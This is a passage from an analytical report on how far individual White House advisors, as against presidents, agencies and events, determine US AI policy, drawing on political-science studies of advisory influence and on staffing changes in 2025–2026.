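# How Much Individual White House Advisors Determine US AI Policy

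## Who advises the president on AI, and what it means to determine policy

A few dozen people advise the president of the United States on artificial intelligence (AI). Some work in the Executive Office of the President, the group of offices that serve the president directly. Others head departments, such as Commerce and the Treasury, that have legal powers of their own. A few have no full-time government job but have direct access to the president. In this report, "White House advisors" means all of these people. Since 2022 they have worked mostly through executive orders, which are written presidential instructions to federal agencies that a later president can revoke. A new president, or sometimes just new staff, can therefore seem to change the country's whole approach to AI, and observers disagree about how much of that change individuals cause.

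The disagreement matters to anyone trying to influence the policy. AI safety advocates, who want policy to reduce severe harm from advanced AI, have limited time and few chances to meet officials. Suppose one of them had spent the summer of 2026 getting to know Susie Wiles, then White House chief of staff, who was fairly open to government oversight of AI models. On 6 November the White House (2026) announced that Stephen Miller would succeed her. If the chief of staff determined AI policy, the advocate lost a great deal that day and should start again with Miller. If President Trump, the Commerce Department or Congress determined it, the advocate lost much less, but could have used that time better from the start.

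### The offices and what they can do

Most White House staff can't give orders to anyone outside their own office. They can draft the papers a president signs, approve other people's drafts or send them back, convene the officials and executives whose cooperation a policy needs, and block proposals, usually by keeping them from reaching the president.

DeBacker (2021) explains in *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight of the National Cyber Director* that the law lets a president delegate presidential power only to the head of a department or agency, or to an official whose appointment needs the Senate's consent. That rules out most White House aides, including the chief of staff and the national security advisor. The executive branch also holds that Congress cannot make a president listen to anyone, even where a statute creates a "principal advisor" on the subject. DeBacker concludes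 that an advisor's influence depends on politics and on the strength of the advisor's relationship with the president.

The chief of staff runs the White House staff and controls much of what reaches the president. No statute gives the post authority over agencies, but whoever holds it has considerable power to bring people together. In April 2026 the government was in a court fight with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, after the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk". Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) reports that the dispute "got elevated to Susie", and that Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Anthropic's chief executive. Wiles could get the two sides talking even though the Pentagon had made the designation.

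The National Security Council staff, under the national security advisor, does similar work for defense and intelligence. It chairs the committees where departments debate and settle on a position, and it drafts the president's national security memoranda.

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) has less leverage. Its director's primary function is to give advice, under the U.S. Code's *Director; Associate Directors* section and the section after it. The director also helps the budget office review research spending and helps the president coordinate federal research. An anonymous source in Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) called OSTP a shop of "thinkers" without the Commerce Department's regulatory authority. Some scientists have wanted the director to have Cabinet rank, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The President's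 Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, and President Biden granted it in 2021.

The Office of Management and Budget is mainly responsible for clearing. Under President Kennedy's 1962 order, agencies send proposed executive orders to the budget director and then to the attorney general for legal review. The office has also reviewed drafts of agencies' major regulations since the Reagan administration, and it writes the rules on how agencies buy and use AI. A budget director can delay a draft for months without the public ever hearing of it.

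Congress created the post of national cyber director in January 2021, and the Senate confirmed the first director that June, according to GAO, the congressional audit agency. Under the U.S. Code's *National Cyber Director* section, the director reviews agencies' budget proposals and prepares plans for responding to major cyberattacks, subject to the president's approval. The director may not direct a criminal investigation, a military operation or an intelligence activity. By DeBacker's reading, the job's only independent power is hiring staff.

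The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology consists mostly of people from outside government. It can only make recommendations, though a seat on it probably improves a member's access to the White House. Its members in 2026 include Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the investor Marc Andreessen.

"AI czar" is an informal title for the person a president picks to coordinate AI policy, usually without authority in statute. The first czar, the investor David Sacks, was formally special advisor for AI and crypto. In a January 2025 order (reproduced by CustomsMobile), Trump told Sacks and the president's science and national security advisors to review everything agencies had done under Biden's main AI order, which Trump had revoked. The order gave Sacks a formal role in deciding what to undo, but no agency to run. The current czar, Jay Clayton, is also director of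 national intelligence. That post requires Senate confirmation, so the law allows Trump to delegate presidential authority to Clayton, which it would not have allowed with Sacks.

Department heads can act in their own name. The Commerce Department includes the Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes export controls, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. Export controls are rules on which foreign buyers may have which goods, here mainly advanced AI chips. In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter imposing export controls on Anthropic, and the company's Fable and Mythos models went offline.

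Trump's order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), divides the work in the same way. It concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency design the testing arrangements, but must consult the chief of staff, the science advisor and the cyber director, among others. The NSA's director decides which models count. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, asks whether the right offices will lead the work, since offices with much of the government's cyber expertise have only consulting roles.

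### Who has held the posts

Dates in the table mark when each person took up the role. A second date marks an exit where nobody followed at once.

| Role | Under Biden | Under Trump |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chief of staff | Ron Klain (Jan 2021), Jeff Zients (Feb 2023) | Susie Wiles (Jan 2025), Stephen Miller (Nov 2026) |
| National security advisor | Jake Sullivan (Jan 2021) | Mike Waltz (Jan 2025), Marco Rubio, acting (May 2025) |
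| OSTP director | Eric Lander (June 2021), Alondra Nelson, acting (Feb 2022), Arati Prabhakar (Oct 2022) | Michael Kratsios (Mar 2025) |
| Budget director | Shalanda Young (Mar 2021, at first acting) | Russell Vought (Feb 2025) |
| National cyber director | Chris Inglis (July 2021), Kemba Walden, acting (Feb 2023), Harry Coker (Dec 2023) | Sean Cairncross (Aug 2025), Jay Clayton, acting (Nov 2026) |
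| AI czar | No czar; Ben Buchanan was special advisor on AI from 2023 | David Sacks (Jan 2025 to Mar 2026), Jay Clayton (Oct 2026) |
| Senior AI policy advisor | No equivalent post | Sriram Krishnan (Jan 2025 to June 2026) |
| Science council | Eric Lander, Frances Arnold and Maria Zuber (2021), later Arati Prabhakar | David Sacks and Michael Kratsios (Jan 2025) |
| Commerce secretary | Gina Raimondo (Mar 2021) | Howard Lutnick (Feb 2025) |

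Most of the turnover on the right-hand side came in 2026. Sacks stepped down as czar in March but stayed on as co-chair of the science council, and *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) describes him as a powerful outside adviser with direct access to Trump. In June, Krishnan, who had worked with Sacks on the AI agenda, was also leaving. *Inside the White House's AI power center* (Axios, 2026) named Ryan Baasch, of the National Economic Council, as the aide continuing both men's work.

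For about six months nobody had the title of czar, and coordination fell to Wiles. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* calls her the "undisputed AI wrangler" who orchestrated the departments involved in AI.

Clayton now has the most titles. He became intelligence director in August and czar at the start of October. On 4 October Trump also put him in charge of a new task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", which reports to the president and the chief of staff, according to the Associated Press story *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), published in Fortune. The task force has 120 days to work, until about the beginning of February 2027. In late November Clayton became acting cyber director as well. *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) reported that he would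 hold that post until the Senate confirms Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. It is less clear how much control these posts give him, because members of the task force disagree about regulation and the chief of staff to whom it reports had been in the job for about a month by early December.

### What "determine" has to mean

A claim that someone determined a policy is vague unless it specifies which part they determined: the goal, the instrument, the terms or the timing. In the June order, the goal was to learn whether a new model has dangerous hacking abilities before it spreads. The instrument was a voluntary arrangement with developers, and the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. The terms allowed the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. The timing was early June, about a month after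 Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed the White House. Basu reports that an earlier plan had a 90-day review and that Trump weakened it after Sacks and industry leaders objected. If that is right, the objectors changed the terms considerably but left the goal mostly unchanged.

The political scientist Fred Greenstein studied the general form of this problem in the 1960s, most fully in *Personality and Politics* (1969). He distinguished whether a person's action was necessary to the outcome from whether someone else in the same position would have acted differently. For example, a budget director who clears an order is necessary to that order, but almost any budget director might have cleared it.

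Greenstein also argued that an individual is likely to make a difference when the situation is open enough that a modest push can change the outcome, and when the person is both well placed and skilled. A brilliant member of the science council may be too far from a decision to affect it. A chief of staff is close to the president's decisions, but can do little about a question the president decided years ago.

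Advisors are likely to have influence under these conditions. Whether they did in a given case can be judged with the replacement test, which is whether the policy would have differed if another plausible person had held the post. The test has four questions.

1. Was a real alternative on the table? A draft, a bill or a proposal that officials were arguing for counts. An option that someone thought of afterwards does not.
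2. Did a plausible other holder of the post favor that alternative? The best candidates are people the president considered for the job, predecessors and successors, and rivals in the same administration. When the czar's job was open in September 2026, for instance, one of the names in circulation was Chamath Palihapitiya, an investor and co-host of Sacks's podcast.
3. Did the outcome move with the person? Policy should shift when the advisor arrives, wins an argument or leaves, and it should shift toward what the advisor wanted.
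4. Did the result survive implementation? If agencies ignore an order, or the next official reverses it within months, the advisor changed a document and not much else.

The second question best guards against the selection effect, in which advisors appear influential because presidents appoint people who already agree with them. If everyone Trump would have considered for czar opposed mandatory licensing, the czar's opposition to it is weak evidence of the czar's influence.

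The third question is hard to answer because staff changes usually coincide with other events that could affect policy. Miller took over from Wiles three days after the president's party lost the Senate in the midterm elections. If AI policy changes over the winter, it will be hard to separate the effect of the staff change from that of the election.

### How far to trust accounts from inside

For decisions of the 1940s to the 1960s, historians can often read what an advisor wrote before the president decided. Memoranda, meeting minutes, diaries and sometimes tape recordings survive, and researchers can check the participants' memoirs against them. Very few such records of recent AI decisions are public. By law, most White House records stay closed for at least five years after a president leaves office, and presidents can keep some closed for twelve. DeBacker adds that offices which only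 advise, such as the cyber director's, fall outside the Freedom of Information Act. Researchers are left with published documents, on-the-record statements, and what anonymous officials tell reporters.

The anonymous officials contradict one another, sometimes within a day. On 19 November, Isenstadt and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump's cyber chief is leaving before Democrats take over the Senate* that Sean Cairncross was stepping down as cyber director, supposedly amicably. Two sources told them that he did not want to serve another two years and was leaving now so the Senate could confirm a successor before January. A day later, Matishak (2026) wrote in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* that Miller had reportedly pushed for the exit, arguing that Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. Both accounts could be partly true, though Cairncross's friends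 would want the first one told, and the second makes the new chief of staff look decisive.

Wiles's role bears directly on the question but is harder to assess. The Information describes her as the unrivaled coordinator of AI policy for eight months, but Axios reported in the middle of that period that she had not typically been involved in it day to day. Her role may have grown after June. Colleagues may also have given her more credit once she had left and nobody was coordinating policy.

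Praise can also overstate an advisor's role, because officials have reasons to flatter someone whose goodwill they need and to credit an ally with a decision that several people made. In June, a senior official said anonymously of Lutnick, "He's fixing a problem. He's not being a problem." The summary line of Gold's 2026 profile of Clayton, *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, is a quotation calling him "hyper-competent".

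On-the-record statements have the opposite fault, since nearly all of them present the administration as united. When Axios reported in September that Commerce and OSTP were competing for control of AI policy, a White House spokesperson called it "fake news". Scott Kupor, who co-chairs the task force, told Curi (2026) that "there is no daylight between the president and anyone else", but *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* also describes senior officials on opposite sides over how much oversight AI companies need. In June, *Susie Wiles dismisses ‘Friday fiction’ she is leaving White House soon* (Irvine, 2026) covered Wiles's public dismissal of a report that she was leaving. She may well have meant it, but five months later she was no longer in the job.

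Some evidence is more reliable than the rest. The text of an order establishes its terms and date, and a leaked earlier draft proves that an alternative existed. An account that embarrasses its source deserves more weight than one from an ally, as does a detail that both sides of a dispute confirm. Even so, the second and third questions of the replacement test will usually have only probable answers for decisions made since 2022.

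There are three competing explanations of how US AI policy gets made. The first is that individual advisors steer it, because presidents have settled opinions on few technical matters and otherwise rely on trusted advisors with access to them. The second is that presidents decide and choose advisors who agree with them, so most of an advisor's apparent influence is the president's own preference. The third is that agencies, Congress and outside events determine policy, and the president's advisors mostly adjust its wording and timing.

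## The view that individual advisors steer policy

Thomas Kalil worked in the White House for 16 years, first on President Clinton's National Economic Council and later in President Obama's OSTP, without ever running a department. He came to believe that people greatly underestimate how much the executive branch does without Congress. According to *Tom Kalil on how to have a big impact in government*, an interview by Wiblin and Harris (2019), individual officials change how agencies spend billions of dollars and whether they enforce a rule. A single sentence in a State of the Union address can get civil servants working on a topic they would otherwise ignore.

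People who think advisors steer policy usually argue that a president can think hard about only a few of the decisions that come up. On the rest, the president may have a goal but no opinion about how to reach it. For example, a president who wants the United States to lead in AI could believe that either strict or very loose export controls would serve that goal. Someone else then has to choose the policy, write its terms and decide when to announce it. On this view, advisors mostly decide things the president has left undecided, so they rarely need to overrule the president.

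Political scientists Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *The Role of Advisors* that advisors affect international crises by offering counsel, controlling the agenda and applying political pressure. People who have worked in or studied the White House describe more specific techniques, five of which come up repeatedly.

### Five means of influence

An advisor who controls the president's papers and calendar can keep a question from coming up at all. George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, cites biological weapons under President Nixon. Only the Army really wanted them, but neither the secretary of defense nor the secretary of state would accept the political damage of recommending a change, so the issue never got to the president. A formal study ordered through the National Security Council finally brought it to Nixon, who then renounced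 the weapons. A subtler trick is to offer the president several options and make sure all but one are obviously bad. George lists four writers who had noticed it by 1972. Gatekeeping fails when the president has other sources. David Sacks, for example, kept direct access to Trump after giving up the czar's job, so he could go around any chief of staff.

Speaking last before a decision helps an advisor because presidents sometimes change their minds late. In 1964 a group of officials was pressing President Johnson to back the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO fleet of nuclear-armed ships with multinational crews. National security advisor McGeorge Bundy intervened near the end, and Johnson did not push the plan. George's sources disagree about whether Bundy was acting as a neutral guardian of the president's options. Trump's cancellation of a planned signing of an AI order in May 2026 may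 be a recent example of a late change. But a late word has little effect on a president who has already decided. In February 1965 Vice President Hubert Humphrey reportedly tried one last time to stop the bombing of North Vietnam. The White House received this coldly and shut him out of its inner councils for months, until he decided to "get back on the team".

Drafting the document is the technique Kalil talks about most. In Statecraft's *Three Principles for Running a White House Office*, he recalls getting a line into the State of the Union address by talking to the speechwriter. Governments act largely through documents, so Kalil told colleagues to work out which document would make or carry out a decision, and then to ask who was drafting it. The drafter chooses the deadline, the lead agency and whether the text says "may" or "shall", and everyone else has to argue for changes. The technique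 fails when nothing depends on the document. Kalil's example is the visitor to OSTP who wants to write a report on gaps in federal research. Staff can organize workshops, draft the report, clear it with the agencies and post it online without changing anything.

Calling a meeting works because most people accept a White House invitation, even from an aide they have never heard of. Kalil also used meetings as deadlines. When Obama invited science fair winners to the White House, the staff spent the weeks beforehand asking organizations to promise, by the day of the event, to do something for science education. Kalil's main warning is that people don't follow up. An agency that hears from the White House once may conclude that the subject isn't a priority, while the White House assumes that work is under way. Some problems also involve too many people to invite. Obama wanted more high schools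 to teach computer science, but the country has about 15,000 school districts.

The last technique is to have a proposal ready when a chance comes. The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account in 1984. As Signé (2026) summarizes it in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, problems, proposals and political conditions develop more or less separately, and government takes up an issue when all three come together in a brief "policy window". A window can be opened by a crisis or by "policy entrepreneurs", Kingdon's term for people who promote a solution and look for openings to get it adopted.

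When the administration prepared an emergency funding request during the Ebola outbreak, Kalil got money added for a project at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The project aimed to turn survivors' antibodies into protection against a new disease much faster than ordinary vaccine development could. Kalil thought it might help with Ebola, but he mostly wanted it for later diseases, possibly including engineered ones.

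Few people who want something from the government come with a specific request. Visitors often told Kalil that their field was extremely important, he says in Greenberg (2023), *Becoming a policy entrepreneur*. When he asked what they wanted him to do, they said he should make it a priority, and many couldn't say what that would involve. He began asking them to imagine that the president would phone anyone on the planet for them, and to say whom he should call and what he should ask for.

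A ready proposal can still fail. Signé cites Thomas Birkland's finding that disasters don't automatically create opportunities for policy change, and that much depends on whether organized groups are already prepared to use them. Later researchers also distinguish getting a proposal onto the agenda from getting it adopted, which depends more on vetoes and how many seats each party holds.

### How Kalil sold nanotechnology

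The National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research program on materials at the scale of billionths of a meter, involved most of these techniques. In the late 1990s Kalil asked scientists what might happen if the government made the field a priority, and he couldn't understand their answers. One concerned a material whose Young's modulus, a measure of stiffness, would reach a certain number of gigapascals. He translated the answers into plain terms, saying the government might be able to detect tumors too small to see, store the Library of Congress in something the size of a sugar cube, and make materials stronger than steel at a fraction of the weight.

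He also needed colleagues to believe him. In 1993 he had seen an early web browser running on DARPA's very fast connection and gone around the White House showing people what the internet would become. When he said nanotechnology mattered, they remembered that he had been right about the internet.

Kalil and the researchers based the program on the broad idea that matter has new and useful properties at very small scales, rather than on one promising material such as carbon nanotubes, so any particular line of research could fail without sinking the program. Clinton then announced the initiative in a speech at Caltech that Kalil had worked on, and committed to doubling federal funding. The president still had to request more money for the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies in his budget, and Congress had to agree. By 2019 total funding had reached $23 billion, under four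 presidents.

This is a fairly strong case under the replacement test. Most other economic aides would probably have done nothing, since by Kalil's account almost no one in government outside the science agencies knew what the field was. However, that account is his own, and the science agencies had good reason to look for another friendly aide if he had not been there. Kalil probably determined when the initiative happened, but it is harder to tell whether it would have happened without him.

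Kalil also worked on an effort to win back a US position in flat-panel displays, which Japan and Korea already dominated, but he doesn't think much came of it.

### Multiple advocacy

George wrote his paper because he thought advisors' influence could be dangerous. If decisions depend on which advisors are skilled and well placed, a president may choose badly because the better option had the weaker advocate. His remedy was multiple advocacy, a managed contest among advisors in which the president has three tasks: make sure someone argues for each serious option, make up for inequalities between advisors, and catch breakdowns in the process before they affect the choice. These inequalities include differences in the president's trust, responsibility for carrying out the policy, and allies in Congress or the press.

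George's argument supports the view that advisors steer policy, since nobody would need to balance advisors whose arguments made no difference. Balancing them also gives the president a way to limit their influence, and Jost and colleagues likewise find that leaders design their decision-making partly to regulate it. But the advisor who manages the debate can start taking sides. The political scientist Alexander Moens argues that this happened under President Carter, whose national security advisor, Zbigniew Brzezinski, went from broker to advocate on questions including arms control and relations with China.

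### Eisenhower and Johnson on Vietnam

The best-known attempt to test how much advice matters is Burke and Greenstein's *How Presidents Test Reality* (1989), which compares two decisions about Vietnam. In 1954, President Eisenhower decided not to intervene when French forces were losing at Dien Bien Phu. In 1965, President Johnson intervened when the government of South Vietnam was close to collapse. Both presidents had aides who favored intervention and aides who opposed it.

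Burke and Greenstein used declassified records and interviews with participants to reconstruct two decisions from 1954, whether to intervene alone and whether to intervene with allies, and three stages in 1965, from the initial escalation to an open-ended commitment. At each point they asked whether the president and his aides had examined the alternatives systematically. They did not try to judge whether the decisions were good.

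They found that Eisenhower's advisory system tested the options much more thoroughly, with aides debating them in an organized way before he chose. Johnson approved one increase after another over six months while his advisors remained far from agreement, and much of their written analysis was never properly considered.

Comparing the two cases can't show whether better-organized advisors would have kept the United States out of the war, because the president, the advisors and the way they worked together all differed. Eisenhower may have been more cautious on this question under any system, and he chose the system he had. The situations also differed. By 1965 Johnson could say that three presidents had committed themselves to defending South Vietnam. According to *No Good Choices*, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he also believed that backing away would have killed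 his domestic program, the Great Society, in Congress. If that belief drove him, orderly staff work might have changed very little.

The details George collected are just as ambiguous. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff, strongly opposed intervening in 1954 and wrote a detailed study to support his position, but he seems to have submitted it after Eisenhower had decided. One former official claimed that Johnson asked for all the options on Vietnam and that his advisors converged on bombing anyway. Other sources suggest that Johnson had made clear that he did not intend to lose South Vietnam, in which case the advisors were following him.

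### Why AI should suit this view

Advisors seem likely to matter more in AI policy than in most fields. AI is technical, so a president depends on someone to explain what a model can do and what a proposed test would detect. It is also new, so most departments have had little time to form a fixed position or hire experts, and one knowledgeable aide can be the main source of expertise for the whole White House, as Kalil was on the internet in 1993. And because few statutes cover AI, an aide drafting an order has many more choices than one working on taxes or air pollution, where decades of law apply.

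The comparison with nanotechnology fails because advisors working on AI now face more opposition. Kalil liked nanotechnology partly because there was "no one on the other side". He contrasts it with the 1996 Telecommunications Act, when a fight between parts of the industry limited officials to options the companies would accept. AI was more like nanotechnology in 2022 than it is in 2026, now that some of the largest companies in the world lobby on it. Signé reports an argument by Khanal and colleagues that big technology companies have become "super policy entrepreneurs", which promote some problems over others, offer their own products as solutions and pay for lobbying and research. An advisor dealing with these companies has less room to steer policy and may also rely on them for technical explanations.

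### What supporters need to show

The most convincing evidence for this view would be a president who leaned one way, heard from a particular advisor and then went the other way, with no outside event to explain the change. Without such a case, supporters could point to policy that shifted after a change of advisor under one president, though they would have to rule out the selection effect.

The claim that advisors choose instruments, terms and timing is much easier to defend than the claim that they choose goals. Kalil's successes mostly support the first claim. Obama was going to request Ebola funding anyway, and Clinton presumably supported research before anyone told him about nanotechnology.

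Critics object that access to the president doesn't guarantee influence. Many people see the president, and some are invited so that the White House can say it consulted them. Hubert Humphrey had little influence even as vice president. Reporters may count meetings because they can't observe how decisions are made.

Supporters can reply that most of the techniques don't depend on winning an argument in the Oval Office. Kalil only added one item to a request that was already going to Congress, while Humphrey tried to change Johnson's mind on one of the largest questions of his presidency. The biological weapons case also supports this reply, because two Cabinet secretaries with plenty of access left the policy alone and a procedural step got it moving. The reply is good for small or technical decisions but weaker for some of the decisions AI safety advocates care about most, such as whether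 the government may stop a company from releasing a model. A president is likely to have a view on that already, or to form one as soon as the companies lobby the White House.

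## The view that presidents decide and choose advisors who agree

Presidents choose most of their advisors, so a president who already has a view on a subject will probably hear those advisors repeat it. The political scientist Stephen Krasner made the classic version of this argument in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972). He was replying to Graham Allison, whose book on the Cuban missile crisis had explained American decisions largely by bargaining among officials with different jobs and interests.

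Krasner thought Allison had treated the president as one player among several, even though the president picks most of the others. Department heads share the president's beliefs more than randomly chosen candidates would. They feel some loyalty to the president for promoting them, and they lose their jobs if they disagree badly enough. Presidents also decide whom to listen to. Being attorney general gave Robert Kennedy no claim to a role in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, but he was at the center of it because his brother relied on him. Even an agency's interests depend partly on the president, who can help or hurt its budget and give its work to someone else.

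Krasner argued against Allison using Allison's own case, the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy's advisory committee began with six options: do nothing, apply diplomatic pressure, approach Fidel Castro secretly, invade, bomb the missiles, or blockade the island. Kennedy had no interest in the first two, so they were dropped at the start, and Krasner considers this the most important decision of the crisis. The advisors' argument over whether to bomb or blockade took place within limits Kennedy had set. After Cuban defenses shot down an American spy plane, the committee decided to bomb an anti-aircraft missile base in response, but Kennedy vetoed the strike.

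Krasner conceded that some options never reach the president and that agencies sometimes make policy themselves. He thought this happened only when the president wasn't paying attention. Since presidents choose what to pay attention to, he traced even these cases back to the president's values.

That last step works better for assigning responsibility than for explaining what happened. Krasner cared a great deal about responsibility. He worried that elections would be pointless if nobody could control the government, and he suspected that leaders liked the bargaining theory because it excused their failures. Voters can reasonably blame a president for what an unsupervised aide did, but if a different aide would have done something else, the aide still made the difference. A theory that counts every case of neglect as a presidential decision also can't be disproved by any record.

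### Who decides when the president is busy

Rosati (1981), in *Developing a Systematic Decision-Making Framework*, compared how Presidents Johnson and Nixon handled the talks with the Soviet Union that led to the SALT I arms agreements. Johnson announced in July 1968 that the two countries would begin talks, according to University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August stopped them. Nixon and his national security advisor, Henry Kissinger, took up the subject in 1969.

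Under Johnson, officials bargained much as Allison would have expected. The arms control agency was formally in charge of the first US proposal, but the Pentagon thought the agency was full of doves. A group around Morton Halperin, a Pentagon official who later became a leading theorist of bureaucratic politics, persuaded the other agencies to let it shape the proposal instead. John Newhouse, whose history of the talks Rosati used, believed that the Joint Chiefs of Staff would agree only if the proposal did not limit missile defenses or ban missiles that carried several independently aimed warheads.

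Under Nixon, the White House took control of foreign policy through Kissinger's staff. Rosati concluded that bargaining among officials is much less common than its theorists assume, and that it matters mainly when the president isn't engaged. If the departments aren't engaged either, a single office can make the decision. When an insurgency broke out in Sri Lanka in 1971, a regional bureau of the State Department handled the US response and no other agency objected, even though Nixon and Kissinger dominated foreign policy.

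Nixon's half of the comparison is doubtful evidence for presidential control, though. Arms Control Wonk's *Nixon, Kissinger, and SALT* (2012), a commentary on about 1,000 pages of the government's records of the talks, describes a president with a "surprisingly uncertain grasp of the issues". Nixon delegated great authority to Kissinger and didn't question his account of events. Kissinger also controlled which officials could reach Nixon. If that is right, one powerful advisor had replaced the bargaining. Krasner and Rosati have good evidence that presidents can take a subject away from the departments, but a president who does so may give it to someone on the White House staff.

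Presidents probably have more control over the choice between options than over what the options are. Monten and Bennett (2010) reached roughly this conclusion in *Models of crisis decision making and the 1990-91 Gulf War*. They found that presidents were strongest in setting the agenda, choosing among options and handling crises, while bureaucratic politics best explained how officials drew up the options. Political scientists writing for Good Authority add that presidents sometimes demand new alternatives, particularly when deciding whether to use force.

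### The selection effect, with numbers

Suppose two successive presidents each receive ten requests to sell advanced AI chips abroad. The first distrusts such sales and appoints a like-minded advisor, who recommends refusing all ten, and the president refuses them. The second likes exports and appoints an advisor who recommends approving all ten, and the president approves them. Policy matches advice in all twenty decisions, so someone comparing the memos with the decisions would think the advisors ran export policy, even though each president chose an advisor who already agreed.

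The record would look the same if neither president had ever opened a memo. The table shows how many of ten requests were refused for each pairing of president and advisor.

| Pairing | If presidents ignore advice | If presidents always follow advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First president, own advisor | 10 | 10 |
| Second president, own advisor | 0 | 0 |
| First president, second president's advisor | 10 | 0 |
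| Second president, first president's advisor | 0 | 10 |

Only the cases in the top two rows occur, and the two columns are identical for those cases. Observing the cases in the bottom rows would settle the question, but presidents don't normally swap advisors.

Real presidents and advisors agree less often than this. If each advisor agreed with the president on only eight of the ten requests, and the presidents still ignored the memos, policy would match advice in 16 of 20 cases. The correlation would still be 0.6, even though the advice had no effect. The other four cases are the useful ones, because in them the advisor and the president wanted different things.

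Advisors sometimes remove their disagreements with the president from the record. Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, called his memos draft recommendations and then revised them to match whatever the president decided, so that historians would find no difference between the two men. The story appears in *Foreign Policy Appointments* (Malis 2024), which is mostly a mathematical model of how leaders choose advisors. In the working version, Malis (2023) also warns that outside events can create a false correlation between advisors and outcomes. For example, a leader who sees a growing foreign threat may appoint a hawk, and the same threat may then cause a crisis that the hawk had nothing to do with.

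### How an advisor the president chose can still change a decision

Malis argues that presidents sometimes have to accommodate their appointees, even though they can dismiss them at will, because appointees have information that they can give to the president in private or use against the president in public.

In the model, a leader chooses an advisor, and then a foreign country decides whether to provoke the leader's country. If it does, the leader must fight or concede. The advisor knows whether fighting is in the national interest, while the leader has only a hunch that is right more often than not. The leader chooses the advisor based on two traits. Bias is the chance that the advisor will recommend the same course whatever the facts are. Independence is the chance that the advisor will protest publicly, for example by resigning, if the leader rejects the advice.

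Malis defines influence as the probability that the leader acts differently because the advisor is there. For a leader who wants to do whatever the facts call for, and supposing that fighting is right half the time, it comes to

influence = ½ × [1 − a(2p − 1)]

where p is the chance that the leader's hunch is right and a is the chance that the advisor is unbiased. Take a leader whose hunches are right 70 percent of the time and an advisor with no bias at all, so that p is 0.7 and a is 1. Influence is then 0.3. In three crises out of ten the leader's hunch is wrong and the advisor corrects it. These two people want exactly the same thing, and the advisor still changes 30 percent of the decisions. So even if presidents only ever appointed people who shared their goals, it wouldn't follow that the appointees had no effect.

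A biased advisor changes more decisions, some of them for the worse. If there is a one in five chance that the advisor would recommend fighting regardless (a is 0.8), influence rises to 0.34. The leader knows about the bias but should still follow the advice, because doing so gives the right decision 90 percent of the time. Once the chance that the advisor would recommend fighting regardless passes about 43 percent, this leader should ignore a recommendation to fight that contradicts the leader's own hunch. For a leader whose hunches are right 90 percent of the time, the limit is only about 11 percent. A biased advisor can therefore strongly influence a president who knows little about a subject, but is of little use to one who knows it well.

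Leaders may even want a hawkish advisor, since foreign countries are less likely to provoke a leader who listens to one. The drawback is that the leader will sometimes fight when it would have been better not to.

An advisor's independence matters most when the leader's mind is made up. A leader who would concede whatever the facts were has no use for private advice, but may follow it to avoid an embarrassing resignation. Malis calculates that the chance of such a leader giving in is never higher than the chance that the advisor would actually protest. Voters notice a resignation because the advisor gives up future influence by leaving. James Mattis resigned as defense secretary after failing to talk Trump out of withdrawing troops from Syria. William Perry considered resigning when President Clinton overruled him on how fast to expand NATO, but stayed because Clinton had given him a proper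 hearing. Malis thinks the difference was that Mattis no longer expected Trump to listen.

Independent advisors also have a drawback for leaders, because when a leader acts sensibly with such an advisor watching, voters can't tell whether the leader is sensible or just constrained by the advisor. Malis therefore expects leaders to choose more loyal advisors when they care a lot about re-election.

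Presidents don't always appoint defense secretaries from their own party. By Malis's count, Democratic presidents had a Republican defense secretary for 17 of their 36 years in office between 1947 and 2023. Republican presidents never appointed a Democrat in their 40 years. This fits the model if Democrats want someone more hawkish and independent than they are. President Obama kept George W. Bush's defense secretary, Robert Gates, who then argued for sending more troops to Afghanistan in 2009. Gates's known willingness to resign made him especially persuasive. Obama chose to have that argument in his administration, but Gates seems to have affected the outcome.

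### What presidents can't select for

Presidents can only select for agreement on questions they can foresee. George W. Bush opposed nation building before he took office and appointed people who shared that view, as Krasner would have predicted. By 2003 he needed advice about occupying Iraq. Saunders (2017), in *No Substitute for Experience*, argues that Bush knew too little about foreign policy to check his advisors' work. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld got control of the postwar planning and fitted it to his own goal of a smaller, lighter military. Two weeks before the invasion, Bush asked the commanding general, Tommy Franks, about postwar plans. Franks replied that there would be "lord mayors" in the major cities, which seems to have satisfied Bush.

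Presidents also appoint people for reasons that have little to do with policy. Bush's choice of Colin Powell as secretary of state reassured people who worried about Bush's inexperience, but Powell was so prominent that he threatened to overshadow the president. Bush then chose Rumsfeld, who went on to shape the occupation of Iraq, partly as a counterweight to Powell.

Saunders compares this with the 1991 Iraq war, when many of the same officials served Bush's father, who had been CIA director and ambassador to the United Nations. They knew he could spot a weak plan, and she judges that his administration assessed the risks of the war's aftermath much better. Because the officials were largely the same, the difference is evidence that presidents matter, though Saunders acknowledges that the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a decade of decay in Iraq also separated the two wars. If she is right,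 the president's own knowledge largely determines how far advisors can steer policy, and both views can be true of different presidents, or of one president on different subjects.

### Telling the two views apart

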